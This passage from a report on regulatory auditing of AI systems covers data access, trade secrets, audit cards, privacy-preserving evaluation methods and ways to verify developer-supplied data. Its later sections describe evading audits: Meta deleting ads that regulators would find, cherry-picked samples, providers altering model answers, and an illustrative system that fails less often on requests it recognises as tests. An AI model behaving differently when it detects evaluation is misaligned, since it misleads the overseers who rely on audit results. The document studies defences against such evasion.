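The ban on access by others makes it difficult to pool records. A bank that collected its applicants' ethnicity under Article 4a couldn't simply give those records to an independent auditor or combine them with another bank's. The article contains no exception for auditors or authorities, and it doesn't explain how the ban fits with the authorities' "full access" to datasets under Article 74. Deletion may also prevent an authority that arrives a year later from repeating the developer's calculation. The developer could keep group totals, but the authority would have to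 trust that they were correct.

Collecting more data can also conflict with the principle of data minimisation, under which organisations should process no more personal data than they need. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) recommend that platforms minimise data to reduce risks to their users. A regulator that wants more records of a small group should therefore be able to explain how many it needs, which it can calculate from the sampling error it will accept.

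### Trade secrets

Trade secrets restrict who can check a result more than they restrict the regulator. Authorities must keep confidential what they obtain under Article 74. When the Commission brings a case about a general-purpose model, the implementing regulation generally lets the accused developer's named outside lawyers and experts see the full file, but the developer's own staff see versions without other companies' secrets. Independent experts who run evaluations for the Commission must also protect what they learn, and the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

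These arrangements let a regulator and a developer examine the same data without exposing it to competitors. But the public may see only the regulator's conclusion. If the regulator found that a lender's test data contained too few rural applicants, an outside statistician might be unable to check that finding. Technical methods can allow some checks without releasing the records.

### Why disclosure may not be enough

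Some laws require published descriptions of data rather than access to the data itself. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of the datasets used in development. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that such rules often fail in three ways. The required information may not serve the rule's stated purpose (a specification gap), its accuracy may go unchecked (an enforcement gap), and it may not change what developers do or what the public understands (an impact gap).

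They separate descriptions of a dataset from three levels of access to it. Their main concern is training data, but the same levels show what a regulator could do about a mismatch in evaluation data:

| What the developer provides | What a regulator could do |
|---|---|
| A description of the data and their sources | Notice an obvious omission, such as a missing region |
| Yes-or-no answers about whether particular items are included | Check for cases it already has |
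| Part of the dataset | Estimate the mix of cases, if the part is a random sample |
| The whole dataset | Compare the distributions and recalculate the score |

A summary could accurately give the number of records and their source without showing that 90 per cent of the applicants were urban. Stricter enforcement wouldn't close this specification gap. The rule would have to require summaries to include the urban share within each group.

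Enforcement is difficult because a regulator often can't verify a developer's description of its data by querying the model. Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking whether the developer really used the data it disclosed and checking whether it disclosed all the data it used. The second check is very hard without knowing what data to look for. It is probably even harder for evaluation data that the developer never used in training.

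### What an audit card would record

A less demanding reform is to make auditors report how they reached their results. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard template with six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Auditors would also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

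The access entry would record whether the auditor could only query the model or also examine its inner workings, whether the safeguards were on, and how much time, money and computing power the auditor had. Limits on data sampling belong under limitations, and the supposed link between the test and real outcomes belongs under assumptions. The card should also state when the result expires, for example after a change in where or how people use the system. That would help the lender whose model stays the same while its applicants change.

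Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published from 2023 to 2025. Under each heading, a report got 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated and 1.15 for how they evaluated it, but only 0.56 for assumptions, 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Thirteen of the 20 reports got 0 for access, and none got 2. The scores measure how much the reports disclosed, not how good the evaluations were.

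For data mismatch, the card would need more detail than its general headings demand. The regulator's card for the lender could include these entries:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Target population | People likely to apply to this lender next year |
| Source and date of evaluation data | National survey of adults, last month |
| Who selected the records | The regulator, at random |
| Known differences from the target | Includes people who would not apply |
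| Group membership | Reported by the people themselves |
| Access to the developer's data | Group sizes and approval rates only |

If the lender filled in the same card for its own test, a reader could tell, without seeing individual records, that the ratios of 0.90 and 0.70 came from different populations. The cards couldn't show which one was closer to the ratio for next year's applicants, and the reader would have to trust that both sides had filled them in honestly.

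## How can developers share evaluation data without exposing people or trade secrets?

An audit card can show that two scores came from different populations, but to correct the scores, a regulator usually needs the developer's data, or at least a calculation that uses it. A developer can hand over its records, release altered copies, take part in a calculation that keeps the records hidden, or send its model to a neutral body that holds the test data.

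### Handing over or pooling records

In the simplest scheme, which Bornstein and colleagues suggest, every developer gives the regulator some or all of its evaluation data. This design lets the regulator do the most, because it sees complete records and can compare the distributions, check how each developer defines an outcome and reweight the score.

A pool has a mix of its own, however, and it depends on who contributes most. Suppose the regulator tests the urban and rural model from earlier on a pool from three contributors:

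| Contributor | Records | Urban share |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 8,000 | 90% |
| Developer B | 1,500 | 50% |
| Regulator | 500 | 40% |

If every record counts equally, the pool is 81.5 per cent urban and the model's disparate impact ratio is 0.89. If every contributor counts equally, the pool is 60 per cent urban and the ratio is 0.82. But if the rule protects a population that is half urban, the correct ratio is 0.78, and the model fails. When records count equally, Developer A can move the ratio closer to the one for its own customers by sending more records.

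The regulator should therefore set the target mix by rule before any data arrive. If the target is half urban, each urban record gets a weight of 0.61 and each rural record a weight of 2.70. Extra urban records from developer A then make the urban approval rates more precise without giving urban records more total influence, provided that applicants of each type get similar results across contributors. The weighting reduces the effective size of the pool from 10,000 records to about 6,000.

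Developers have little reason to contribute to the pool because it is a public good, so everyone benefits from a more precise test whether or not they helped to build it. If nine firms have each given 1,000 records, a tenth firm's 1,000 would reduce the standard error by only 5 per cent, but that firm would bear the full risk of exposing its customers. A regulator could pay contributors, but a flat price per record would attract the wrong data. In the example, another 1,000 urban records would raise the effective size by about 120 and another 1,000 rural records by about 2,400, so a rural record is worth roughly 20 times as much.

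Bornstein and colleagues consider pooling suitable if the data can be anonymised. That is hard to do, because removing names often doesn't hide who people are. For example, eighty years of birth dates and two sexes give about 58,400 combinations. If the 8,000 residents of a district were spread evenly over them, about 87 per cent would have a combination that was unique in the district. Anyone who knew a neighbour's birth date could probably find that neighbour's row and learn their income and whether the lender refused them. Conversations with a language model are even harder to anonymise, because users type in their employers, illnesses and relatives' names.

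Deleting the records after the audit doesn't undo the disclosure, which is Garcia Bourrée's (2025) objection to a scheme in which the auditor receives real labelled data and must delete them after use. Pooling also exposes trade secrets. With a few thousand applications and the lender's decisions on them, a competitor could work out the lender's income rule by finding the income at which approvals begin.

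### Releasing noised or synthetic records

P2NIA, the scheme that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose, gives the auditor protected records instead of real ones. It has six steps:

1. The auditor tells the platform how many records it wants and which protected group it will study.
2. The platform runs its model on a set of its own records and attaches the model's decision to each one.
3. The platform chooses a way to protect the records. It can add noise to them, or train a generator that produces artificial ones.
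4. The platform produces the number of protected records that the auditor asked for.
5. The platform sends them to the auditor.
6. The auditor calculates the fairness measure from them, without querying the model.

Developers can protect people in the data with *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much a release can reveal about any one person. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any possible release by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. At an epsilon of 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at 10 it is about 22,000. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give 0.01, 0.1 and about 0.7 or 1.1 as typical values, but note that practitioners use values up to 10 and that Apple reports using 4 or 8.

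The simplest way to add noise is *randomised response*. The platform keeps each value with probability p and otherwise replaces it with one of the other possible values at random. For a field with k possible values,

p = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

Since the auditor knows p, it can correct the totals. For a yes-or-no field, if a share λ of the released values are "yes", the estimated true share is

(λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

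At an epsilon of 1, p is 0.73. If the model approves 42 per cent of group B, about 46.3 per cent of the decisions will be approvals after noise is added, and the formula converts this back to 42 per cent.

The correction magnifies sampling error. If the platform adds noise to both group membership and the decision, and the groups are equal in size, the gap in the noised data is only (2p − 1)² times the real one. The auditor has to divide by that factor, which multiplies the standard error too. The next table shows the result for 5,000 records and approval rates near one half:

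| Epsilon | Yes-or-no values kept | Share of the gap left in the noised data | Standard error of the corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.2% | Over 500 points |
| 1 | 73% | 21% | 6.6 points |
| 2 | 88% | 58% | 2.4 points |
| 4 | 98% | 93% | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.98% | 1.4 points |

At an epsilon of 10, the main setting in the P2NIA experiments, randomised response changes only about one yes-or-no value in 22,000. This gives very weak privacy, which accounts for much of the accuracy at that setting. At an epsilon of 1, the auditor would need about 22 times as many records to get the same precision.

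The epsilons of a record's columns add up, so the guarantee for a whole person can be weaker than the one for each column. A record in *Adult* has 14 columns, counting the true outcome and the model's decision. If each column gets an epsilon of 10, as the formula suggests, the person's total epsilon is 140. Splitting a total of 10 evenly among the columns would mean keeping 67 per cent of yes-or-no values unchanged.

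#### Synthetic records

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also test two generators of synthetic data, MST and AIM. Both select some small tables of counts, such as decisions by sex, and add noise to them. They then fit a statistical model to all the noisy tables and draw artificial people from it. MST first measures the possible tables roughly, then uses the results to select which ones to measure precisely. AIM selects tables in rounds, using its earlier measurements to allocate the remaining privacy budget. AIM can be more accurate but takes more computation.

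The researchers made both generators preserve every relation between group, true outcome and decision, because the fairness measures depend on them. The generators also preserved 12 other pairs of columns, chosen at random. *Adult* has 88 other pairs, so an auditor can't assume that the generated data will correctly answer questions about relations that weren't deliberately preserved. For example, the auditor couldn't safely reweight the records by urban share if the generator had not preserved the joint table of area, group and decision.

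To check demographic parity alone, the platform only needs to release the group totals used in the equivalence test, with a little noise added. Exact totals can reveal one person's outcome. If a lender reports 31 approvals among 40 members of a group one week and 31 among 41 the next, the new applicant was refused. Standard noise for an epsilon of 1 typically changes each total by one or two people, which would add less than a tenth of a percentage point of error to the gap in approval rates between groups of 2,500. Randomised response adds far more error because it alters every record separately. It makes sense when nobody can be trusted with the real data, but here the platform already holds them.

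#### What the experiments found

The experiments used *Adult* and the newer census data for California, and measured each method's error against the model's fairness on the platform's real test records. With an epsilon of 10, randomised response did at least as well on all three fairness measures as the baseline auditor, who invents profiles at random, and the synthetic data clearly reduced the error. As the sample grew, the three privacy methods approached the true parity gap at about the same speed.

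Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then fixed the sample at 5,000 records and varied epsilon from 0.001 to 10. Accuracy was high at the highest values and fell as lower values made the privacy stronger. On the Californian data, MST and AIM gave unstable results at intermediate values, while randomised response was more predictable but needed a higher epsilon to converge on the right answer.

The baseline auditor did worst on *Adult* at every epsilon, but it is a weak comparison. It lost even at an epsilon of 0.001, where randomised response keeps a yes-or-no value only 50.025 per cent of the time, so the released data are practically random. A real regulator would usually have at least a census. A better test would compare P2NIA with an auditor who uses another state's records.

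P2NIA removes the difference between the auditor's mix of cases and the platform's, whether or not the platform's users are the right target population. It protects people but not companies, because an accurate release has to reveal the makeup of the platform's users and how its model treats them, which the platform may consider a trade secret.

### Calculating with records that stay hidden

A regulator can sometimes have its analysis run on a developer's data without seeing the data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial in which outside researchers studied the video platform Dailymotion this way. The company put its data on a secure server and gave the researchers mock data to use while writing their code. It then reviewed the code, ran it on the real data and returned the result, which was that Dailymotion's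 algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. This avoided an extensive legal review. But Dailymotion could see every question and refuse any of them, which would be unacceptable for a regulator checking compliance.

*Secure multi-party computation* lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Its simplest form splits each number into random-looking shares. Suppose one employer has 12 women in senior posts and another has 30, and they want only the total. All sums keep only the remainder after division by 1,000, so the first employer can split 12 into 731 and 281, and the second can split 30 into 405 and 625. Each employer sends one share to each of two servers. One server adds 731 and 405 to get 136, and the other adds 281 and 625 to get 906. Adding these results gives 1,042, which leaves 42. Neither server can work out an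 employer's figure from the shares it holds, unless the two servers cooperate.

The Open Data Institute describes how Boston University used this approach to combine employers' payroll data for a study of pay gaps. The employers had found it hard to agree on a trusted body to hold the data, and sharing payroll records could have exposed them to lawsuits. Removing that risk may therefore encourage contributions as much as any payment would.

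*Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for hiring. The employer holds the model's outputs and the hiring results, while a third party asks candidates for details such as ethnicity and stores their answers only as shares. The two then calculate the fairness measure together. The calculation leaves out candidates who decline to answer, which could create a mismatch between the candidates audited and the full pool. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) treats public acceptance as a condition for such audits to work.

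#### LinkedIn's two-party audit

LinkedIn, the professional network, faces that problem on a large scale. Only about 6 per cent of its US members have reported their race or ethnicity. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe a system that the company now uses to test its ranking models. One team holds estimates of members' race and a product team holds the model's results. The calculation works as follows:

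1. The first team estimates each member's probability of belonging to each of six groups from their surname and postal area. It also uses the members' own answers, after applying randomised response with an epsilon of 4.5, which changes 5.26 per cent of them.
2. It encrypts the member numbers and the probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
3. The product team adds a second layer of encryption to the member numbers, shuffles the rows and returns them. It also sends its own table, with encrypted member numbers and encrypted results.
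4. The first team adds its layer to the product team's member numbers. The order of the layers makes no difference, so a member who is in both tables now has the same code in each. The team matches the rows and deletes the codes.
5. It decrypts the probabilities and uses them to calculate weighted totals of the results, which stay encrypted. The encryption allows a party to add values, or multiply them by a known number, without reading them.
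6. It multiplies the top and bottom of each group's fraction by the same random number and sends both to the product team, which decrypts and divides them. The random number cancels out.

For group j, the result is

Σ P(member i is in j) × v_i / Σ P(member i is in j)

where v_i is the model's result for member i. The method never assigns anyone to a single group, but it can understate a gap. Suppose half of the members have an 80 per cent chance of belonging to group B and the other half a 20 per cent chance, and that results depend only on a person's actual group. The formula then finds just 36 per cent of the real gap, so 18 points would appear as 6.5. If results depend on the postal area instead, the error can go the other way.

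LinkedIn had considered simpler systems, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024). One would have added noise to members' answers, stored them encrypted, and decrypted them for each test. The company rejected it partly because it would have kept a lasting table of deliberately false labels about real people.

Osoba and colleagues report two production tests in which encryption protected the data. Neither a system that ranks members nor one that recommends items showed a statistically significant difference between groups. But for the recommendation system, every group's quality score was below 80 per cent of the average for the system's full test data. An average can't be higher than all of its parts, so the audited members can't have been representative. Osoba and colleagues think the most likely reason is geography. The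 audit left out members outside the United States, because the race estimates rely on the US census, and members in certain states, because of local privacy laws.

Secure computation is most useful when the two sides hold different facts about the same people, as when the bank lacked ethnicity data and the census lacked savings data. The protocol can link the two files only if they cover the same people and share an identifier, so a regulator with a separate national sample would have no records to match.

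Osoba and colleagues don't report what their system costs. It calculates confidence intervals by recomputing the encrypted totals for 1,000 resampled datasets, though many computers can share the work. Mistakes are also hard to spot when nobody can read the intermediate figures. Both parties belong to one company, so the project doesn't show how long a regulator and a developer would take to agree on terms. *Secure Multiparty Computation* (2025), from America's DataHub, gives a rough idea of what a project between organisations costs. It lists an award of $1,350,447 for a case study that lasts about a year and includes setting up the agreements needed to obtain the data. That project produces statistics and doesn't audit AI.

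### Running a private test on a private model

A regulator testing a language model may want to hide its prompts from the developer while the developer hides its model from the regulator. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that many proposals for outside testing protect only the developer. Some, for example, require the developer to view and approve all the audit code.

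A *secure enclave* can protect both sides. It is a sealed-off part of a computer whose processor encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The processor also signs a fingerprint of the software inside, which lets outsiders check what is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a test of this kind:

1. One side rents the machine and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
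2. Both sides ask for the signed fingerprint and compare it with that of the software they expect.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its prompts, each with the code needed to run them.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. It may see a version with secret parts blacked out, if a program has checked that those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
5. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they agreed on.

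The main risk is that the cloud company and the chip maker collude, or that someone finds a flaw in the chip or the software.

In 2024, the UK's AI institute and Anthropic ran the first trial with a government body and an AI company. They tested GPT-2, an old public model, on biology questions. Beers and Toner report that the test took under two hours once everything was in place. But the questions were also public, and there were only five of them, according to Trask and colleagues, so neither side risked exposing confidential information.

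*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of a prototype by running 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs such models.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
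| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

A test of a million tokens (words or parts of words) would cost $58 and take more than six days in the enclave, compared with $1.20 and less than an hour and a half on the GPU. A regulator could easily afford the $58. The delay would be a problem, but the drop in accuracy matters more for an audit. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, and the compressed version did about as badly outside it. An enclave that can't hold the full model can therefore produce a wrong score even with the right data.

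Newer enclaves include GPUs. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a pilot in which both sides had real secrets. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, on unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The non-profit AVERI encrypted the prompts and judged the answers. A second test used the Singapore AI safety institute's private prompts about content that would be harmful in that country.

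The pilot didn't provide all the protections in the design. The evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary, a limit AVERI accepted. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild parts of the system software to confirm its fingerprint. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the enclave, so the evaluators had to rely on Google for much of what the enclave was meant to guarantee. A regulator would do better to rent the machine from a company other than the model's developer.

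Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5 per cent, but they take that figure from a 2023 article by the chip maker Nvidia, not from their pilot. They consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacles.

A secret test in an enclave doesn't by itself remove a data mismatch, because the regulator's prompts may still differ from what people ask. But the developer could also load its own evaluation data, and the enclave could run the model on both datasets and release only the difference in scores with its confidence interval, which is all the equivalence test needs. The developer could also load its own set-up and run it on the secret tasks to see whether the prompts or the tools caused a disagreement. Neither pilot did this, but the technology seems to allow it.

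### Leaving sealed test data with a neutral holder

A neutral body can also keep one test set and score every developer's model on it. For example, companies send face-recognition software to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs it on government photographs that it doesn't give them. In medicine, hospitals can hold the test data. Trask and colleagues mention MedPerf, an MLCommons platform that tests medical models on data that never leave the institution that owns them. If several hospitals take part, the regulator should look at the model's score at each hospital as well as the average, since the original sepsis model did much better in some health systems than in others.

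Every developer's model is then tested on the same cases and labels, so the data can't explain a difference between two developers' scores. But a sealed set becomes less representative as the population changes. Suppose a set is 90 per cent urban and matches a lender's applicants when the holder collects it. If the urban share of applicants then falls by 10 points a year, the sealed set will still give a ratio of 0.91 after four years, but the true ratio will have fallen to 0.78. The holder could replace a quarter of the records every year, so that none is more than four years old. It should run some models on both the old and new sets to see how much of any change in scores comes from the data.

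#### Leakage through repeated use

Developers can infer some of what is in a sealed test set from their scores. If the holder reports an exact score out of 1,000, a developer can submit two models that differ only on one kind of case. The difference in score shows whether the set includes such cases and, if so, which answer counts as correct. Reporting only a pass or fail reveals at most one bit of information per submission, while an exact score can reveal about ten.

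Picking the best of many attempts also inflates the result. Trask and colleagues cite research in which a leading AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best. Suppose 27 versions all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and their chance errors on a 1,000-case test are independent. The highest-scoring one will score about 82.5 per cent on average, without being any better than the others. The holder should therefore limit the number of submissions and publish how many each developer made.

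Drawing cases at random from a larger collection, as the FDA recommends for medical images, slows the leakage but doesn't stop it. If a holder has 20,000 cases and uses 1,000 at a time, 20 random draws will use about 64 per cent of the collection at least once. AILuminate keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has processed, and the Google pilot drew on it. If a developer runs such prompts on its own servers, it could see them and later train on them, even by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. An enclave lets the holder use the reserve without giving it to the developer.

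#### Who chooses the contents

Secrecy makes a badly chosen test hard to notice. If the holder forgot to include applicants who come through a broker, developers couldn't tell, and the public would see only the final scores. If the holder relied on developers for its data, the largest contributor would also shape the test, as it does with pooled data.

The best remedy is to let people decide what the test should cover without giving them access to the cases. AILuminate does something like this. Working groups that include AVERI wrote its list of hazards and the criteria for a violation, while outside suppliers wrote the prompts under confidentiality agreements. For a test of lending models, the regulator could publish the target population, the number of cases from each group and the collection dates. An independent statistician could then check the sealed records against that description.

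### Choosing a design

Slides by Walton describe the choice between these techniques for model audits as a trade-off between accuracy, privacy and the amount of computation required. Group totals with added noise take little computation and are probably sufficient to check a parity gap. If another organisation holds the group membership of the people in the developer's records, the regulator needs secure computation. It needs an enclave to keep its prompts secret from the developer. Handing over full records makes sense when the regulator doesn't yet know why two scores differ, provided that few people see the records and the law allows it. None of these methods shows that the developer supplied genuine records.

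| Design | What moves | Who sees individual records | Mismatch it can remove | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Real records, to the regulator | The regulator | Different mixes of cases, if a rule sets the weights; different labels, if the records show how each side defined them | Privacy and trade secrets; little incentive to contribute |
| Noised or synthetic data | Altered records or totals | Only the developer sees real ones | The auditor's ignorance of the developer's mix | Less accuracy or weaker privacy; questions outside the preserved relations may get wrong answers |
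| Secure computation | Encrypted values or shares | Each side sees only its own | Group membership missing from the developer's file | Specialist work ($1.35 million for one statistics project); needs the same people in both files |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted model and test data | Each side sees only its own | None with one test set; with both sides' data, it can measure the difference | Legal agreements and code review; trust in the chip maker and cloud company |
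| Sealed test set | The model, to the holder | The holder | Differences between developers' test data | Regular replacement of cases; outsiders can't easily check the contents |

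## How can a regulator trust data that a developer supplied?

Facebook once gave researchers badly incomplete data by mistake, and its parent company, Meta, later changed what regulators would find when they searched for themselves. A regulator needs safeguards that work in both cases, because at first it often can't tell a mistake from an attempt to mislead.

### A mistake and a deliberate clean-up

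Through the research consortium Social Science One, Facebook shared a very large dataset on how people used links on its site. The data was supposed to cover all users, but in September 2021 the company announced that the US figures left out everyone whose political leanings it couldn't detect, about half of its US users. Researchers had already been using the data for two years, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

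In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) measured the error's effect on one result. Fake news made up 10 per cent of clicks in the original data for December 2018 and 7 per cent in the corrected data. Both figures were far above the 2.5 per cent in a representative panel run by the research company Nielsen, mainly because the Facebook dataset covered only links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times. The error made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests it was a mistake rather than an attempt to mislead.

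The second case comes from a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025). In 2024, Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public Ad Library for scam advertisements as a simple test of how well the company dealt with them. According to internal documents, Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used in such searches, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in one week and none in the last four days of that week. Japan did not introduce the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared, and Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook".

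Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said there was nothing misleading about this, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. But the test result can be misleading even if the ads are really deleted. Suppose a country has a million ads, 20,000 of them scams, and the regulators' searches would find 500 of the scams. Deleting those 500 leaves the regulators with none to find, but reduces the share of scams among all ads only from 2.00 to 1.95 per cent.

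Staff wrote in the documents of making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists", which is evidence of intent. The regulators could not have learned of that intent from the search results. A random sample of all current ads would have given them a much more accurate picture, whatever Meta intended.

### Letting the regulator draw the sample

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro et al., 2025) found that samples selected by a developer can pass statistical tests of representativeness and still make an unfair model look fair. It recommends that auditors ask for a large sample that the developer has not chosen, apply several tests to it, and keep the right to see the full dataset or request more records.

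Before the regulator can draw its own sample, the developer has to fix the dataset. It can do this with a *commitment*, a short code computed from the data and a secret random number. The code reveals nothing about the data, and the developer can't later produce different data that match it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer commits to every record in its file and states how many there are.
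2. The regulator picks record numbers at random.
3. The developer hands over those records, and the regulator checks them against the commitment.
4. The regulator calculates the compliance score from them.

The developer can't favour convenient records, because it doesn't know which ones the regulator will pick until it has committed to them all. But the sample can only represent the file, so if a developer has accidentally left out half of its users, as Facebook did, a perfectly random sample will leave them out too.

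Larger samples make selection harder to hide. On the *Adult* dataset, where the true disparate impact ratio was 0.30, the most flattering selected sample that passed all of Lafargue and colleagues' tests had a ratio of 0.54 when it contained a tenth of the records and 0.42 when it contained a fifth. On another dataset, with a true ratio of 0.67, these ratios were 0.95 and 0.84. Even the larger of those two samples would have passed the four-fifths rule, so a large sample still needs to be selected at random.

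A regulator needs to sample small groups separately. deVadoss considers a system that fails 15 per cent of people in a group that makes up 1 per cent of users, and 2 per cent of everyone else. If the limit on failures is 5 per cent, a random audit of 400 cases clears the system 85 per cent of the time. Testing the group reliably requires 312 of its members, and finding that many by drawing at random from all users would take about 31,200 cases. If the committed file records group membership, the regulator can draw the 312 people directly from the group.

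#### Sampling from live use

A regulator can also sample a system's real use after deployment. In deVadoss's version, the auditor randomly decides which future requests to check and publishes a commitment to that list before the first request arrives. Independent reviewers later judge the system's responses to those requests, and the auditor reveals the list so that others can verify it. Neither the developer nor the system has access to the list in advance.

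deVadoss calculated the benefit for an artificial system with a true failure rate of 6 per cent, against a limit of 5 per cent. The system fails only 2.4 per cent of the time on requests that it recognises as tests. An audit of 400 separately written cases clears it 74 per cent of the time if it recognises all of them, and 9 per cent of the time if it recognises half. The hidden sample of real requests clears it 0.2 per cent of the time.

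Like any data from live use, the sample represents current users but not future ones. The design works only if the reviewers are independent of the developer and the system can't detect which requests they are reviewing.

### Checking the file against other sources

A regulator with access to the full dataset can use two-sample tests to compare it with the sample that an auditor received. But even a huge dataset can be incomplete, as was one with 10 trillion cells that Facebook gave researchers. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the error by comparing the dataset with separate information that Facebook had released about its top posts, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*.

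A regulator can make similar checks on a lender's file. It can pick people from the file and ask them whether their details are right, which tests whether the records are genuine. It can also start with people it knows applied, perhaps from a credit agency's records, and look for them in the file, which tests whether the file is complete. Suppose it looks for 100 such people. If the lender has left out 5 per cent of its applicants at random, the regulator has only a 0.6 per cent chance of finding all 100. If the lender has left out 1 per cent, that chance is 37 per cent, so the regulator would need to look for more people.

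Small disagreements between sources are worth following up. Before Facebook announced the error, Allen and colleagues had applied its 100-share cut-off to the Nielsen panel and found that fake news made up 7 per cent of clicks, compared with 10 per cent in Facebook's data. At the time, other explanations seemed possible, such as differences between phone and desktop users. Facebook's corrected data also gave 7 per cent, so the missing users probably accounted for the whole gap.

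Verifying a developer's claim can also take less data than working out the answer from scratch. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) builds on a result about quantities such as the number of different kinds of record in a population. If there are N possible kinds, estimating such a quantity takes roughly N random records, but checking an untrusted party's claim about it takes roughly √N. For a million possible kinds, estimating takes about a million records and checking takes about a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

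The regulator may have to send the developer messages based on its own sample, which could expose the people in it. Du and colleagues study how to prevent this with differential privacy, and their results suggest that some of the saving may disappear when the privacy limit is very strict. A regulator can check simple claims without this theory. For example, with 400 random records from the right population, it can check a claimed urban share of 90 per cent to within about 3 percentage points.

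### Control questions

Sampling controls which cases enter the test, but a developer that runs the model itself could still alter some of the answers. Very few changes may be enough. In Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, the smallest number of altered answers that can hide an excess parity gap is

(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

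With 200 people in each group, two altered answers out of 400 can hide one percentage point.

The auditor can guard against this with control questions, to which it already knows the model's normal answer, for instance because it has asked them through the public service. If a developer alters m of n answers, the auditor has k control questions, and each one stays unrecognised with probability q, the chance of catching at least one altered answer is

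1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

With 20 control questions that the developer can't recognise (q = 1), the auditor has about a 10 per cent chance of detection if the developer alters 0.5 per cent of the answers, and a 64 per cent chance if it alters 5 per cent. If the developer recognises half of the control questions, the 64 per cent chance falls to 40 per cent. Control questions therefore expose large changes more reliably than small ones. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting changes to 0.5 per cent of the answers (two in 400), the auditor would need about 600 control questions, more than the audit itself contains.

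The formula also assumes that any changed answer is evidence of manipulation, but a language model may answer the same question differently from one day to the next. If that happens with 1 per cent of questions, an honest developer has an 18 per cent chance of failing at least one of 20 control questions. The auditor should therefore ask each control question several times beforehand and treat a single mismatch as a reason to investigate.

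### Hiding the questions in a larger set

Godinot and colleagues' protocol, published in August 2026, makes it harder to get away with a few well-chosen changes. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a large set of cases, say 2,000.
2. The developer runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers.
3. The auditor picks a smaller set at random, say 400, and retrieves those answers by *private information retrieval*. In this technique, the developer's computer combines an encrypted request with the whole table of answers, so it can't tell which answer the auditor has taken.
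4. The auditor calculates the parity gap and checks the control questions.

The auditor learns no more about the model than it would from an ordinary audit of 400 cases. The developer can no longer adjust its answers to fit the exact test. If it wants to pass with probability 1 − δ, it can be sure of doing so by keeping the gap in the larger set below the limit by a margin of

√( 2 ln(4/δ) / n_min )

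where n_min is the number of people from the smaller group in the auditor's sample. The margin allows for the chance that the random sample has a larger gap than the full set.

Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for a developer that wanted to hide half of its parity gap. The next table shows the results for three of their seven settings, with 50 control questions and q = 0.8:

| Data and groups compared | True gap | Answers altered, known test | Answers altered, hidden test | Chance of detection |
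|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 points | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% → 90% |
| Credit card defaults, sex | 2.8 points | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% → 36% |
| Hate speech posts, language | 0.8 points | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% → 2.8% |

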